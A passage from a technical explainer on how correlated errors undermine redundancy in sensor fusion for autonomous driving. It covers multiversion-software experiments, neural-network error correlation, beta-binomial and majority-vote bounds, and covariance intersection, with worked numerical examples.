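Both formulas come from research on conventional software. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and combining the outputs by vote. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that the programs would fail together even if the teams never spoke, because some inputs are harder than others for any programmer. In the paper's model, the input takes the place of the weather, and p(C) is the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on that input. The excess of joint failures is the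 variance of p(C) across inputs.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. Inputs that are hard under one method may be easy under another, so a covariance, which can be negative, replaces the variance. This was an argument for deliberately giving the teams different methods rather than just keeping them apart.

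Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs.

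In *Analysis of Faults in an N-Version Software Experiment* (1990), Brilliant, Knight and Leveson looked for the mistakes behind these failures. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors. In other cases, apparently different errors caused failures on the same inputs, because those inputs were difficult special cases in several parts of the problem. The second finding matters for perception because it means two systems can fail together without sharing a fault.

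The experiment used small programs written by students, and its failure counts do not transfer to today's software. But it does show that developing programs separately is not enough to make their errors independent.

### Neural networks trained apart

Researchers can control what two neural networks share more easily than what two programmers share. Gottschalk and colleagues varied whether the two networks in a pair shared their training images, their architecture and the method for setting their starting weights. They tested all eight combinations on handwritten letters and small photographs, with ten runs of each.

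When both networks learned from the same images, ρ was 0.71 for letters and 0.73 to 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate images lowered ρ to 0.57 to 0.58 for letters and 0.65 to 0.66 for photographs. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. However, the two architectures differed only by one extra layer, so the test provides little evidence about networks built on different principles.

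Training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation between their errors but did not reduce shared errors, because it also made the networks less accurate. Their error rate was about 10% on letters, against 9% for the pairs with shared images, and 34% on photographs, against 28%. With these figures, the formula for two error events gives a probability of about 6.5% that both networks misread a letter, whether or not they shared training images. For photographs, the probability that both are wrong rises from 22% with shared images to 26% with separate ones. The probability that both networks are wrong is therefore a better design target than correlation alone.

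The loss of accuracy is puzzling because Gottschalk and colleagues write that they trained every network on half the data to keep the comparison fair, and a network's accuracy cannot depend on which images its partner was trained on. The pairs probably differed in some other way, which may also explain part of the fall in ρ.

They then trained networks to make different errors. When one network in a pair answered wrongly, they penalized the other for assigning a high probability to the same wrong answer. A strong penalty pushed ρ below 0.3 for letters, but average accuracy fell from over 91% to roughly 72%. A mild penalty was more useful. It lowered ρ to around 0.5 and raised the accuracy of the pair's combined answer by almost one percentage point, from about 93.5%.

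The penalty applies only when both networks give the same wrong answer, not whenever both are wrong. If one network reads a Q as an O, the other can avoid the penalty by reading it as a G. This helps a vote, because wrong answers do the most harm when they agree, but both networks are still wrong on the same input.

Gottschalk and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of five networks. They also made a simple imitation of different sensors by rotating three-dimensional handwritten digits to five angles and flattening each view into an image. Each network learned from one angle, and all five had to recognise the same digits.

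| Group of five networks | Mean ρ | Accuracy of single networks | At least one right | At least three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, trained separately | 0.67 | 91% | 96% | 92% |
| Letters, moderate penalty | 0.53 | 85–91% | 97% | 90% |
| Letters, strong penalty | 0.43 | 39–91% | 93% | 64% |
| Digits from five angles, trained separately | 0.24 | 70–82% | 97% | 82% |
| Digits from five angles, strong penalty | 0.15 | 17–75% | 88% | 22% |

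All five separately trained networks misread the same letter in about 4% of cases. If their errors were independent and occurred at a rate of 9%, this would happen in about 0.0006% of cases. At least three networks were right on 92% of letters, only one percentage point better than a single network. The strong penalty reduced the mean correlation mainly by ruining the accuracy of some networks, which often erred together.

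Using different views reduced the dependence between errors much more than different training did. Mean ρ fell to about 0.25, and at least one of the five networks was right slightly more often than with letters, although the individual networks were considerably less accurate. All five were still wrong together on about 3% of digits, roughly 30 times the rate their individual accuracies would imply if their errors were independent. One likely reason is that a badly written digit looks odd in every view. The networks also learned from the same set of digits, so any gap in that set affected all five.

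These experiments used small networks and small image sets. The five angles are views of one digital object, without fog, dirt or the physical differences between light, laser pulses and radio waves. Gottschalk and colleagues say that the findings do not apply directly to camera, LiDAR and radar, and they leave open whether a decorrelation penalty would help with those sensors. Real sensors could do better than the five angles because they measure different physical quantities, or worse because a snowstorm can degrade all of them.

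### Measurements on real sensors

Few published studies appear to report error correlations between cameras, LiDAR and radar on the same real drives. Several recent studies examine closely related questions but do not report them.

Zhou, Sattari and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving*, measured how much of the data in nuScenes and Argoverse 2 is duplicated. Neighbouring cameras often show the same object, and LiDAR often covers objects that the cameras already show well. When they removed duplicate labels from overlapping camera views and retrained a detector, its score improved in three overlap regions of nuScenes, in one case from 0.66 to 0.70 out of 1. On Argoverse 2 the score barely changed. These results show where two sensors could check each other, but not how often both are wrong there.

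Perception may even be harder where camera views overlap. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites an earlier finding, from work on the Graph-DETR3D system, that position errors were concentrated in regions covered by two cameras. A plausible reason is that these regions lie at the edges of the images, where the frame cuts objects off. If so, the two cameras share a weakness in the regions where they are redundant.

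*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* itself comes closest to a measurement. It compares a camera detector with a LiDAR detector on each object and relates their disagreements to attributes of the object. Disagreements on real objects can be converted into an error correlation if the miss rates are also known. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of objects that each detector misses, and d the share that exactly one of them misses. Adding p₁ and p₂ counts every object that both miss twice, so

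P(both miss) = (p₁ + p₂ − d) / 2.

If two detectors each miss 8% of objects and their misses are independent, they disagree on 14.7% of objects. With the camera and LiDAR figures from the fog example, they disagree on only 10.4%. At given miss rates, more frequent agreement means that the two sensors miss more of the same objects, even though it can look reassuring.

Even this calculation can understate the problem. The miss rates come from comparing detections with human labels, and annotators usually work from the same recordings as the detectors. A pedestrian who shows up in neither the images nor the LiDAR data may never get a label, so the test omits a case in which both sensors failed.

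## How assuming independence distorts the fused uncertainty

Many fusion methods assume that errors are independent because they have no measured error correlation. Groß and colleagues observe that existing uncertainty fusion often relies on this assumption. The simplest such method, naive fusion, multiplies the uncertainty estimates of the individual outputs and uses the product as the joint uncertainty.

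If errors are independent, multiplying their individual probabilities gives the probability that every input is wrong at once. If errors tend to coincide, the product is too low. A system that votes can fail even when some inputs are right, so the probability that every input is wrong is not its probability of failure.

### Ten frames at 0.08

For ten frames with an uncertainty of 0.08 each, the product is 0.08¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹¹. In the 90/10 example, where the network misreads 2% of frames in clear approaches and 62% in degraded ones, the probability that all ten frames are wrong is

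0.9 · 0.02¹⁰ + 0.1 · 0.62¹⁰ ≈ 0.00084,

or about one approach in 1,200. The product is too low by a factor of 78 million. Clear approaches contribute practically nothing to the sum. The result depends on how common degraded approaches are and how bad they are, and the average of 0.08 contains neither number.

For two outputs, dividing the joint probability from the correlation formula by p² gives the size of the mistake:

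P(both wrong) / p² = 1 + ρ(1 − p)/p.

When two sensors each err with probability p = 0.08 and their errors have correlation ρ = 0.44, the true probability that both err is about 6 times the product of their individual error probabilities, which is the value independence would give. If each sensor errs once in ten thousand cycles, the same correlation makes the true probability 4,400 times the product, and even a correlation of 0.01 makes it about 100 times the product. For a given correlation, the more reliable the individual sensors are, the larger the factor by which the product underestimates the true probability.

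### The beta-binomial model

Measured values of p and ρ are enough to correct the product for two outputs, but correcting it for more requires an assumption about how the error probability varies between approaches. A common choice is the beta-binomial model, which replaces the two conditions of the 90/10 example with a continuous range. In this model, each approach has its own misreading probability, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and can take many shapes.

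Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori, in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*, express this model in terms of p and ρ. The probability that n frames are all wrong is a product of n factors. The first is p, and the factor for frame i + 1, after i wrong frames, is

P(next wrong | i wrong so far) = (p(1 − ρ) + iρ) / (1 + (i − 1)ρ).

With p = 0.08 and ρ = 0.44, the factors are 0.08, 0.48, 0.64, 0.73 and so on, rising to 0.89 for the tenth frame. Their product is about 0.0064, nearly eight times the figure from the 90/10 example. In the beta-binomial model, the chance of another error keeps rising with each wrong frame, because a long run of errors suggests that this is one of the few approaches in which the network misreads nearly everything. In the 90/10 example, that chance never exceeds 0.62, however many frames have been wrong.

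Hisakado and colleagues also describe a "binomial plus" model. Errors are independent in most approaches to a sign, but in a small share of approaches every frame is wrong, as might happen if the network never learned that sign variant. Matching the same p and ρ requires a share of 3.7% and a per-frame misreading probability of 4.5% in the other approaches.

| Model | Two frames both wrong | All ten wrong | At least six of ten wrong | At least one of ten wrong |
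|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0.0064 | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00004 | 0.57 |
| 90/10 example | 0.0388 | 0.0008 | 0.068 | 0.26 |
| Beta-binomial | 0.0388 | 0.0064 | 0.050 | 0.24 |
| Binomial plus | 0.0388 | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.39 |

The last three models have the same error rate p and pairwise correlation ρ, but the probability that all outputs are wrong differs among them by a factor of 44. So p and ρ do not determine the joint probability. Hisakado and colleagues show that it takes N conditions to determine the joint distribution of N interchangeable outputs. They plotted several models of 30 outputs with equal p and ρ, and the distributions had very different shapes.

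Which of the three models is most cautious depends on the fusion rule. The 90/10 example has the lowest probability that all ten frames are wrong but the highest probability of six or more errors, because a degraded approach usually causes errors in most frames but rarely in all ten. Using short runs of errors to distinguish the 90/10 example from the beta-binomial model would take a lot of data, because the probability of three wrong frames in a row is 0.024 in the former and 0.025 in the latter.

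### Agreement and disagreement

Suppose two frames can each report one of two classes, "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian", and both report the same one. Then they are either both right or both wrong. If errors are independent, the probability that the shared answer is wrong is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²) = 0.0064 / 0.8528 ≈ 0.75%.

The product of the uncertainties is 0.64%, which is slightly too low because it doesn't account for agreement ruling out the cases where exactly one output is wrong. The gap grows with the uncertainty. For two outputs with an uncertainty of 0.4 each, the product is 0.16, but the correct figure under independence is 0.31.

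With ρ = 0.44, both frames are wrong with probability 0.0388 and both are right with probability 1 − 0.16 + 0.0388 = 0.8788. When the frames agree, their shared answer is therefore wrong with probability 0.0388/0.9176, or about 4.2%. Agreement from a second frame roughly halves the 8% risk of error, whereas under independence it would cut the risk to less than a tenth of its original value.

The product is a much worse estimate of the fused uncertainty when the frames disagree. Exactly one frame is then wrong, and if nothing distinguishes the two, the fused output is wrong half the time. The product is still 0.64%, because the formula uses only the uncertainties, not the classes.

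If errors are independent, agreement between frames or sensors is stronger evidence when there are many classes, because the errors would rarely land on the same wrong class. But errors with a common cause often land on the same wrong class, as when a sticker makes a 30 speed limit sign look like an 80 in every frame.

### Adding log-odds at every frame

Many systems use a recursive Bayes filter, which updates the probability of each class whenever a new frame arrives instead of waiting for ten frames and then multiplying. The filter accounts for agreement and disagreement, so it avoids the fault just described, but it usually still assumes independence.

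The odds of a class are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. If readings are independent given the true class, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by each reading's likelihood ratio, which is the reading's probability under that class divided by its probability under the alternative. If each reading has an error probability of 0.08, a reading that favors the class multiplies the odds by 0.92/0.08 = 11.5, which adds ln 11.5 = 2.44 to the log-odds. Starting from even odds, ten such readings raise the log-odds to 24.4, for a calculated error probability of 2.5 · 10⁻¹¹.

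In the 90/10 example with two classes, all ten readings are right with probability 0.735 and all wrong with probability 0.00084. The correct log-odds are therefore 6.8, and the error probability is 0.11%. The first reading adds 2.44 to the log-odds, the second only 0.68, and each later one about 0.46. The ten agreeing readings provide as much evidence as 2.8 independent ones.

In the binomial-plus model, further agreement after the third reading slightly lowers the confidence. Ordinary approaches produce an occasional error, so a unanimous series becomes a sign that this may be an approach in which every frame is wrong.

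*On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping* (Marques, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) studies overconfidence in software that builds a three-dimensional map of a room and labels each small cube of space as chair, wall and so on. The most common rule multiplies the class probabilities from all images that show the cube. In the paper's example, a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 in each of 50 images from nearby viewpoints. The images contain almost no evidence, but multiplying the probabilities gives 88% confidence in the second class.

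Improving the calibration of single-image predictions barely improved the calibration of the fused map. Marques and colleagues calibrated two networks on 21 scenes and then mapped 100 others. For one network, the calibration error of single pixels fell from 0.124 to 0.114, while that of the finished map fell only from 0.451 to 0.450. For the other, calibration improved for single pixels but became slightly worse for the map. When they tuned the same adjustment on the map instead, the map's error fell to about 0.18 for both networks, but the single-pixel error rose to 0.55 and 0.66. This is probably because single-image predictions have to be underconfident for their sum over many images to be well calibrated.

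Besides dependence, Marques and colleagues list uneven viewpoints, mistakes in the geometry and single outliers as causes of these map errors. One frame with a stated error probability of 0.001 shifts the log-odds by 6.9, nearly as much as three frames at 0.08. If that frame is wrong, it can outweigh several correct ones, and *Robust Fusion for Bayesian Semantic Mapping* (2023) criticises existing methods for fully trusting the network's predictions. It instead gives less weight to frames in which the network lacks relevant training. This limits the damage from one confident mistake, but the effect of a mild mistake that recurs in every frame can still accumulate.

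### Averaging measurements

For a quantity such as distance, the joint uncertainty is a variance. Let n frames each measure the distance with error variance σ², and let any two of the measurement errors have correlation ρ. (Here ρ refers to the size of the errors, not to error events.) The variance of a sum consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

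Var(average) = (nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²) / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If n frames measure the same quantity with independent errors, each with variance σ², the variance of their average is σ²/n, which goes to zero as frames accumulate. If every pair of errors instead has the same positive correlation ρ, the variance falls only towards ρσ². Averaging cannot remove this remaining variance because it comes from error that all frames share, such as the effect of a slightly tilted camera.

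Suppose a single measurement has a standard deviation of 1 metre. If errors are independent across frames, the average of ten frames has a standard deviation of 0.32 metres. With a correlation of ρ = 0.44 between the errors in any two frames, it is 0.70 metres, and averaging more frames cannot bring it below 0.66 metres.

Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the effective number of independent observations, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). At ρ = 0.44, averaging ten frames reduces the variance only as much as averaging about two independent frames would. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, about 2.3, however many frames are averaged. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied such limits for any set of dependent information sources, focusing on normally distributed errors, and found the upper bounds on precision "remarkably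 low".

The effective number applies to variances and shouldn't replace n in the product rule. Raising 0.08 to the power of 2.0 gives an all-wrong probability of 0.006. This happens to match the beta-binomial model, but it is seven times the probability in the 90/10 example and a sixth of the probability in the binomial-plus model.

With unequal sensors, naive fusion can make an estimate worse while appearing to improve it. Take one sensor with a variance of 1 and another with a variance of 4. The usual rule weights each measurement by its precision, which is the inverse of its variance, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the stated variance is 0.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.44, the actual variance is

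0.8² · 1 + 0.2² · 4 + 2 · 0.8 · 0.2 · 0.44 · 2 ≈ 1.08.

The better sensor alone would have had a variance of 1. An engineer who knew the correlation could choose better weights, but the second sensor would still add almost nothing. *Analysis of Set-theoretic and Stochastic Models for Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, by Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, gives a formula for the best achievable variance, which here is 0.996.

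### Correlation that fades with time

A constant correlation suits causes that outlast the series. If the correlation depends on the distance between frames, write ρₖ for the correlation of frames that are k apart. *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) gives the variance of the average for this case:

Var(average) = (σ²/n) · [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρₖ], summed over k = 1 to n − 1.

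The weight 1 − k/n accounts for a series having fewer pairs of frames that are far apart than close together. If the correlation is the same at every distance, the expression reduces to the earlier formula.

The amount of information in ten frames depends on how quickly the correlation between their errors fades. If the correlation starts at 0.44 and is multiplied by 0.44 with each further frame, ten frames provide as much information as 4.4 independent ones. If it instead fades as slowly as in the earlier example of degraded stretches averaging 20 frames, they provide only as much as 2.4.

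The uncertainty has no floor in this case, so more frames always help eventually. *Algorithms for Dynamical Fermions*, a work on physics simulations, where successive samples are also correlated, derives that in a long series it takes 1 + 2A correlated measurements to reduce the variance as much as one independent measurement does. Here A is the sum of the correlations over all distances between measurements. For the slowly fading example, 1 + 2A is about 16 frames. A sign rarely stays in view long enough for the extra frames to help much. At ten frames a second, three seconds of images reduce the variance about as much as 3.5 independent frames would.

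A faster camera adds little independent information, because the correlation between errors fades with elapsed time, not with the number of frames. In the slowly fading example, doubling the frame rate means one second of images is equivalent to 2.5 independent frames instead of 2.4.

### The same data counted twice

Dependence is greatest when the same data enters the fusion twice. Reinhardt and colleagues describe two nodes in a sensor network. Node B receives information from node A, and node A then fuses B's estimate with its own. If A treats the two estimates as independent, its stated uncertainty falls even though it has received no new information.

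Repeatedly exchanging estimates makes this much worse. Suppose two cars each measure the position of a cyclist with independent errors and variance σ². They exchange their estimates and average them, and the variance correctly falls to σ²/2. If they keep exchanging this shared estimate without taking new measurements, and each treats the other's copy as new evidence, the stated variance falls to σ²/4, then σ²/8. After ten exchanges, it is 512 times too low.

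Double counting can also happen inside a single system. Jeong, Park and Imani (2025), in *Uncertainty-Weighted Fusion of Image and Synthetic Event for Video Anomaly Detection*, look for unusual events in surveillance video. They compute a motion signal by subtracting consecutive images and fuse it with features of the images, weighting each by its precision. Both inputs come from the same camera, so a fault in its images can affect both, although the motion signal is still useful because it emphasises changes that a single image can't show.

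Jeong and colleagues then carry the fused estimate forward in time and add each new frame's precision to the accumulated total. For frames of equal variance σ², the stated variance after n frames is σ²/n, as if the frames were independent. The hundredth frame therefore receives a weight of only 1%, so the estimate hardly moves even if the scene has just changed. A later refinement network corrects some errors in the fused features, but the update rule has no term for correlation between frames.

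### When independence overstates the risk

Assuming independence doesn't always make a system look safer than it is. The probability that at least one of ten frames is wrong is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, if errors are independent. In the 90/10 example it is

1 − (0.9 · 0.98¹⁰ + 0.1 · 0.38¹⁰) ≈ 26%.

Both cases average 0.8 wrong frames per approach. When the errors are concentrated in a few approaches, more approaches have no errors.

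If a hidden condition C stays constant across n outputs and their errors are independent given C, the shared condition makes it more likely that all the outputs are wrong and also more likely that all are right. Let p(C) be the probability that an output is wrong under C. The average of p(C)ⁿ can never be smaller than the nth power of the average of p(C), because the nth power is a convex function, and the same is true of (1 − p(C))ⁿ. Assuming independence therefore understates the probability that all outputs are wrong. It also understates the probability that all are right, so it overstates the probability of at least one error.

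Whether assuming independence makes an estimated error rate too high or too low therefore depends on how the car uses the outputs. If the car brakes as soon as any of its three detectors reports a pedestrian, and both missed pedestrians and false alarms have shared causes, assuming independence underestimates the number of missed pedestrians and overestimates the number of false alarms.

When errors are negatively correlated, assuming independence overstates the fused variance instead of understating it. The camera and radar discussed earlier are an example, since they were wrong together less than half as often as independence implies. For two measurements of equal variance σ², Reinhardt's formula for the fused variance simplifies to σ²(1 + ρ)/2. At ρ = −0.5 the fused variance is σ²/4, half the σ²/2 that naive fusion gives.

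Such cases are rare when there are many outputs. The beta-binomial formula allows slightly negative correlations, but the lower limit given in *Markov counting models for correlated binary responses* (2013) works out to only −0.009 for ten outputs with an error probability of 0.08.

### Current methods and the case for the assumption

New methods still commonly assume independence. In *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection*, Venkatachalam, Islam and colleagues (2026) combine a camera detector and a LiDAR detector to find pedestrians. They run each detector on samples with and without a pedestrian and record how often each confidence score occurs in each group. The ratio of the two frequencies is the likelihood ratio for that score. They multiply the ratios from the two sensors, which is correct if the scores are independent given whether a pedestrian is present. Fog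 can violate this assumption by lowering both scores for the same pedestrian.

To deal with fog, they train one network to summarise the image region around each detection in a single number, the context, and others to adjust each sensor's log-likelihood ratio using that number. They argue that the independence assumption is more plausible once the context is known. This holds only to the extent that the number captures everything that makes the sensors err together, and a timing fault or a gap in the training labels may not show up in the image region.

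A subtler problem is that the derivation treats every context as equally likely with and without a pedestrian. Venkatachalam and colleagues note that the context may include the object's appearance. If so, evidence of a pedestrian in that image region can be counted twice, once in each sensor's correction. Training the networks jointly may offset some of this, since it adjusts the corrections to produce a good fused score.

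On recorded drives with simulated fog, the method reached an average precision of 56% at all fog levels, a relative gain of 14% over fusion without context. This result is good evidence for using context but provides little evidence about independence, because average precision depends only on how a detector ranks its detections. Doubling every log-odds value would make the probabilities far more extreme without changing the ranking.

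*CodecMotion-OAD* (2026), a method for recognising actions in live video, also reports that combining two detectors' log-odds scored higher than combining their probabilities arithmetically, by 0.30 to 0.94 points across seven pairs of detectors. In one pair, only 30.2% of all false positives were common to both detectors, which the paper presents as evidence that they complement each other. But 30% is a large overlap for independent errors. Two detectors with equal and independent false-positive rates would reach it only if each gave a false alarm in 46% of the cases where nothing was happening.

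Dempster–Shafer theory, an alternative to combining probabilities, also treats the sources of evidence as independent, as Hummel and Manevitz (1987) point out in *Combining Bodies of Dependent Information*. They proposed a parameter for the degree of dependence.

Developers have good practical reasons to keep assuming independence. They can combine finished detectors without retraining them or collecting data on joint errors, and they can see how much each detector contributed to the result. Venkatachalam and colleagues cite an earlier fusion rule, derived from conditional independence, that improved pedestrian detection with colour and thermal cameras by more than 13%.

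If the system only has to choose a class, overcounting is often harmless. With ten equally reliable frames from one camera, the naive log-odds are too large, but they usually favour the same class as the correct ones. The choice can be wrong when some sources are more dependent than others. Suppose three cameras, each with an error probability of 0.08, indicate one class, and a radar with an error probability of 0.01 indicates another. Naive fusion chooses the cameras' class because their contributions to the log-odds total 7.3, while the radar contributes 4.6. If all three cameras look through the same dirty windscreen and always err together, their total contribution should be only 2.4, and the system should choose the radar's class.

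Naive fusion can improve the average quality of the stated uncertainty. In the traffic-sign experiment by Groß and colleagues, naive fusion had a Brier score of 0.0490, slightly better than the 0.0498 from attaching the latest frame's uncertainty to the voted class, but it was far more overconfident. Taking the highest uncertainty of any frame scored worse than both, at 0.0588.

For two outputs, the ratio formula gives the correlation ρ at which the true probability that both are wrong reaches twice the product of their error probabilities. If each output has an error probability of 0.08, this happens at ρ = 0.087. If each errs once in ten thousand cycles, it happens at ρ = 0.0001.

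## Fusion rules for unknown dependence

Engineers who have not measured the error correlation can still derive a range for the fused uncertainty from the individual uncertainties alone. The range covers every possible dependence between the errors, so a guarantee has to state its unfavourable end.

### Bounds that hold under any dependence

Let n outputs have error probabilities p₁ to pₙ. All of them can be wrong only if the most reliable one is wrong, so the all-wrong probability cannot exceed the smallest of the pᵢ. At least one output is wrong whenever the least reliable one is wrong, so the probability of at least one error cannot be less than the largest pᵢ. It also cannot exceed their sum, because the sum counts every case with an error at least once:

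P(all wrong) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one wrong) ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ.

These are the Fréchet bounds. For ten frames that each have an error probability of 0.08, the probability that all are wrong is at most 0.08, and the probability of at least one error is between 0.08 and 0.8. If the frames are always wrong together, both probabilities are 0.08. If no two frames are ever wrong in the same approach, the probability of at least one error is 0.8, so no formula that uses only the ten error probabilities can guarantee tighter bounds.

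The bounds require all the probabilities to describe the same situation, and uncertainty estimates can easily violate this. In the fog example, the network misreads 2% of frames in clear weather and 32% in fog. Suppose one frame's estimator does not account for the weather and always outputs 0.08, while another frame's estimator detects fog and outputs 0.32 in fog and 0.02 in clear weather. Both are calibrated. In fog, the smaller estimate is 0.08, but both frames are wrong with probability 0.32², or about 0.10. The Fréchet bound still holds, because each frame's error probability in fog is 0.32, and 0.08 is the average over all weather.

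### Taking the minimum or the maximum

Opportune fusion uses the lowest uncertainty of any frame as the joint uncertainty. Groß and colleagues consider this valid as long as the single estimates are never overconfident. That condition is sufficient if the system also adopts the reading with the lowest uncertainty. If the system takes a majority vote instead, the lowest uncertainty is an upper bound only on the probability that all frames are wrong. Suppose three frames have error probabilities of 0.02, 0.08 and 0.08, and the two weaker frames always make the same mistake at the same time. The vote is then wrong in 8% of approaches, four times the stated 2%.

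Real estimators are sometimes overconfident, and as Groß and colleagues point out, choosing the lowest estimate selects those cases. If the true error probability is always 0.08 but the estimator outputs 0.01 in a random tenth of frames, the minimum after ten frames is 0.01 in 65% of series, and this share grows with more frames.

Worst-case fusion uses the highest uncertainty of any frame. This is usually cautious, since a vote tends to be right more often than its least reliable frame. But the maximum is only the lowest possible probability that at least one frame is wrong, so it can't be a general upper bound on the risk. Even a majority vote can have a higher error probability.

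The maximum also never falls during a series. If glare raises one frame's uncertainty to 0.6, the joint uncertainty stays at 0.6 for the rest of the approach, even if the next nine frames are clear. Groß and colleagues warn that such caution cancels the benefit of fusion and can make a system unusable or restrict its performance.

### How often a majority can be wrong

Three frames vote, each with error probability p. The average number of wrong frames is 3p, whatever the dependence. Every wrong majority uses up at least two wrong frames, so

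2 · P(majority wrong) ≤ 3p, and therefore P(majority wrong) ≤ 1.5p.

This limit is reached if exactly two frames are wrong, with the same wrong class, in a share 1.5p of approaches, and all three are right in the rest. Each of the three possible pairs is the wrong one with probability 0.5p. Each frame belongs to two pairs, so its error probability is p, as required. At p = 0.08, the vote is wrong in 12% of approaches, while a single frame is wrong in 8%. The probability that all three frames are wrong is zero.

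*Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) gives an upper limit of 2K/(K + 1) times p on the error probability of a majority vote, where K is the number of voters, which must be odd, and p is each voter's error probability. The worst case comes from earlier work by Kuncheva and colleagues. The factor is 1.67 for five voters and approaches 2 as K grows. In the traffic-sign experiment, a wrong vote at the tenth frame required at least five misreadings, and the average series contained 0.789. The guaranteed upper limit on the vote's error rate is therefore 0.789/5, or about 16%. The measured rate was 3.69%.

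The worst case requires errors to occur in pairs but never in threes, a pattern that a common cause such as fog does not produce. If errors are independent given a hidden condition with misreading probability q, the majority of three is wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³. The ratio of this probability to q is 3q − 2q², which has a maximum of 1.125 at q = 0.75. The limit for this kind of dependence is therefore 1.125p, or 9% at p = 0.08. The vote's error rate reaches this limit if the network misreads each frame with probability 0.75 in some approaches and makes no errors in the others.

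### Covariance intersection

Covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997, is the standard rule for fusing estimates of quantities such as position when the correlation between their errors is unknown. The robotics text *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents it as the conservative choice when a system combines the results of separate filters or reuses information from a map.

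Take two estimates x₁ and x₂ of the same distance, with variances P₁ and P₂. Naive fusion adds their precisions, 1/P₁ + 1/P₂. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of the precisions instead, with a weight ω between 0 and 1:

1/P = ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂

x = P · (ω · x₁/P₁ + (1 − ω) · x₂/P₂).

The weights on the precisions add up to 1, so the rule never gives the fused estimate more precision than the better of the two estimates has. If both estimates contain the same data, as when two cars exchange results, the rule counts the shared data once.

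The stated variance P is never too small, and in one dimension the proof needs a single inequality. The error of the fused estimate is a sum s + t, where s is the contribution of the first estimate's error and t that of the second. For any two numbers s and t,

(s + t)² ≤ s²/ω + t²/(1 − ω),

because the right side minus the left side equals ((1 − ω)s − ωt)² / (ω(1 − ω)), which cannot be negative. Averaging the left side gives the actual variance of the fused estimate. The average of s² is (Pω/P₁)² · P₁, and that of t² is (P(1 − ω)/P₂)² · P₂. Inserting both, the right side becomes P² · (ω/P₁ + (1 − ω)/P₂), which is P. The correlation between s and t never enters, so the bound holds for every correlation.

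*A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) gives the corresponding proof for positions in several dimensions, where covariance matrices replace the variances. They note that the guarantee holds only if the input covariances are not too small. Covariance intersection therefore protects against unknown correlation but not against a sensor that understates its error.

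When two estimates each have variance 1, covariance intersection gives a calculated variance of 1 for every weight ω, because the calculated precision is ω + (1 − ω) = 1. Naive fusion gives 0.5. If the weights are equal, the fused estimate is the plain average, whose true variance is (1 + ρ)/2.

| Correlation ρ of the errors | True variance of the average | Naive fusion | Covariance intersection |
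|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |

At ρ = 0.8, covariance intersection overestimates the variance by 11%, and the true variance is 80% higher than the value naive fusion gives. If the errors are independent, naive fusion gives the true variance and covariance intersection gives twice that.

### Choosing the weight

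Any weight between 0 and 1 is safe, so engineers choose the one that minimizes the stated uncertainty. In one dimension, this selects the better estimate. For sensors with variances of 1 and 4, the best weight is 1, and the weaker sensor contributes nothing. The resulting variance of 1 is lower than the 1.08 that naive fusion produced in the earlier example with ρ = 0.44.

In one dimension, covariance intersection is thus the minimum rule applied to variances, and it is just as vulnerable to overconfident inputs. Reinhardt and colleagues object that it would select a single outlier with a small stated variance over many sources with large ones. They tried assuming that the correlation is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. For two estimates of variance 1, averaging over that range gives a variance of 0.5, the same as naive fusion. They acknowledge that the averaged variance can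 be too small and use the averaged estimate only to choose ω. The assumption of a uniform correlation is also implausible for successive frames, because shared causes make positive correlation much more likely than negative.

Covariance intersection reduces variance much more when the sensors are accurate in different directions. Suppose a camera locates a car with a variance of 0.1 m² sideways and 4 m² in distance, and a radar has the opposite strengths. By symmetry the best weight is one half, and the fused variance in each direction is 1 / (½ · 10 + ½ · 0.25), or about 0.2 m². The total over both directions falls from 4.1 to 0.39 m², and this bound holds for any correlation between the sensors' errors. Naive fusion would give half that total.

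Always using a weight of one half avoids the search for the best weight, but the fused estimate can then have a larger total stated variance than one of its inputs. Forsling and colleagues give an example in which one estimate has a variance of 1 in both directions and the other has variances of 10 and 0.5. With equal weights, the total stated variance is 2.48, compared with 2 for the first estimate alone. The best weight on the first estimate, 0.97, improves on 2 only in the third decimal place.

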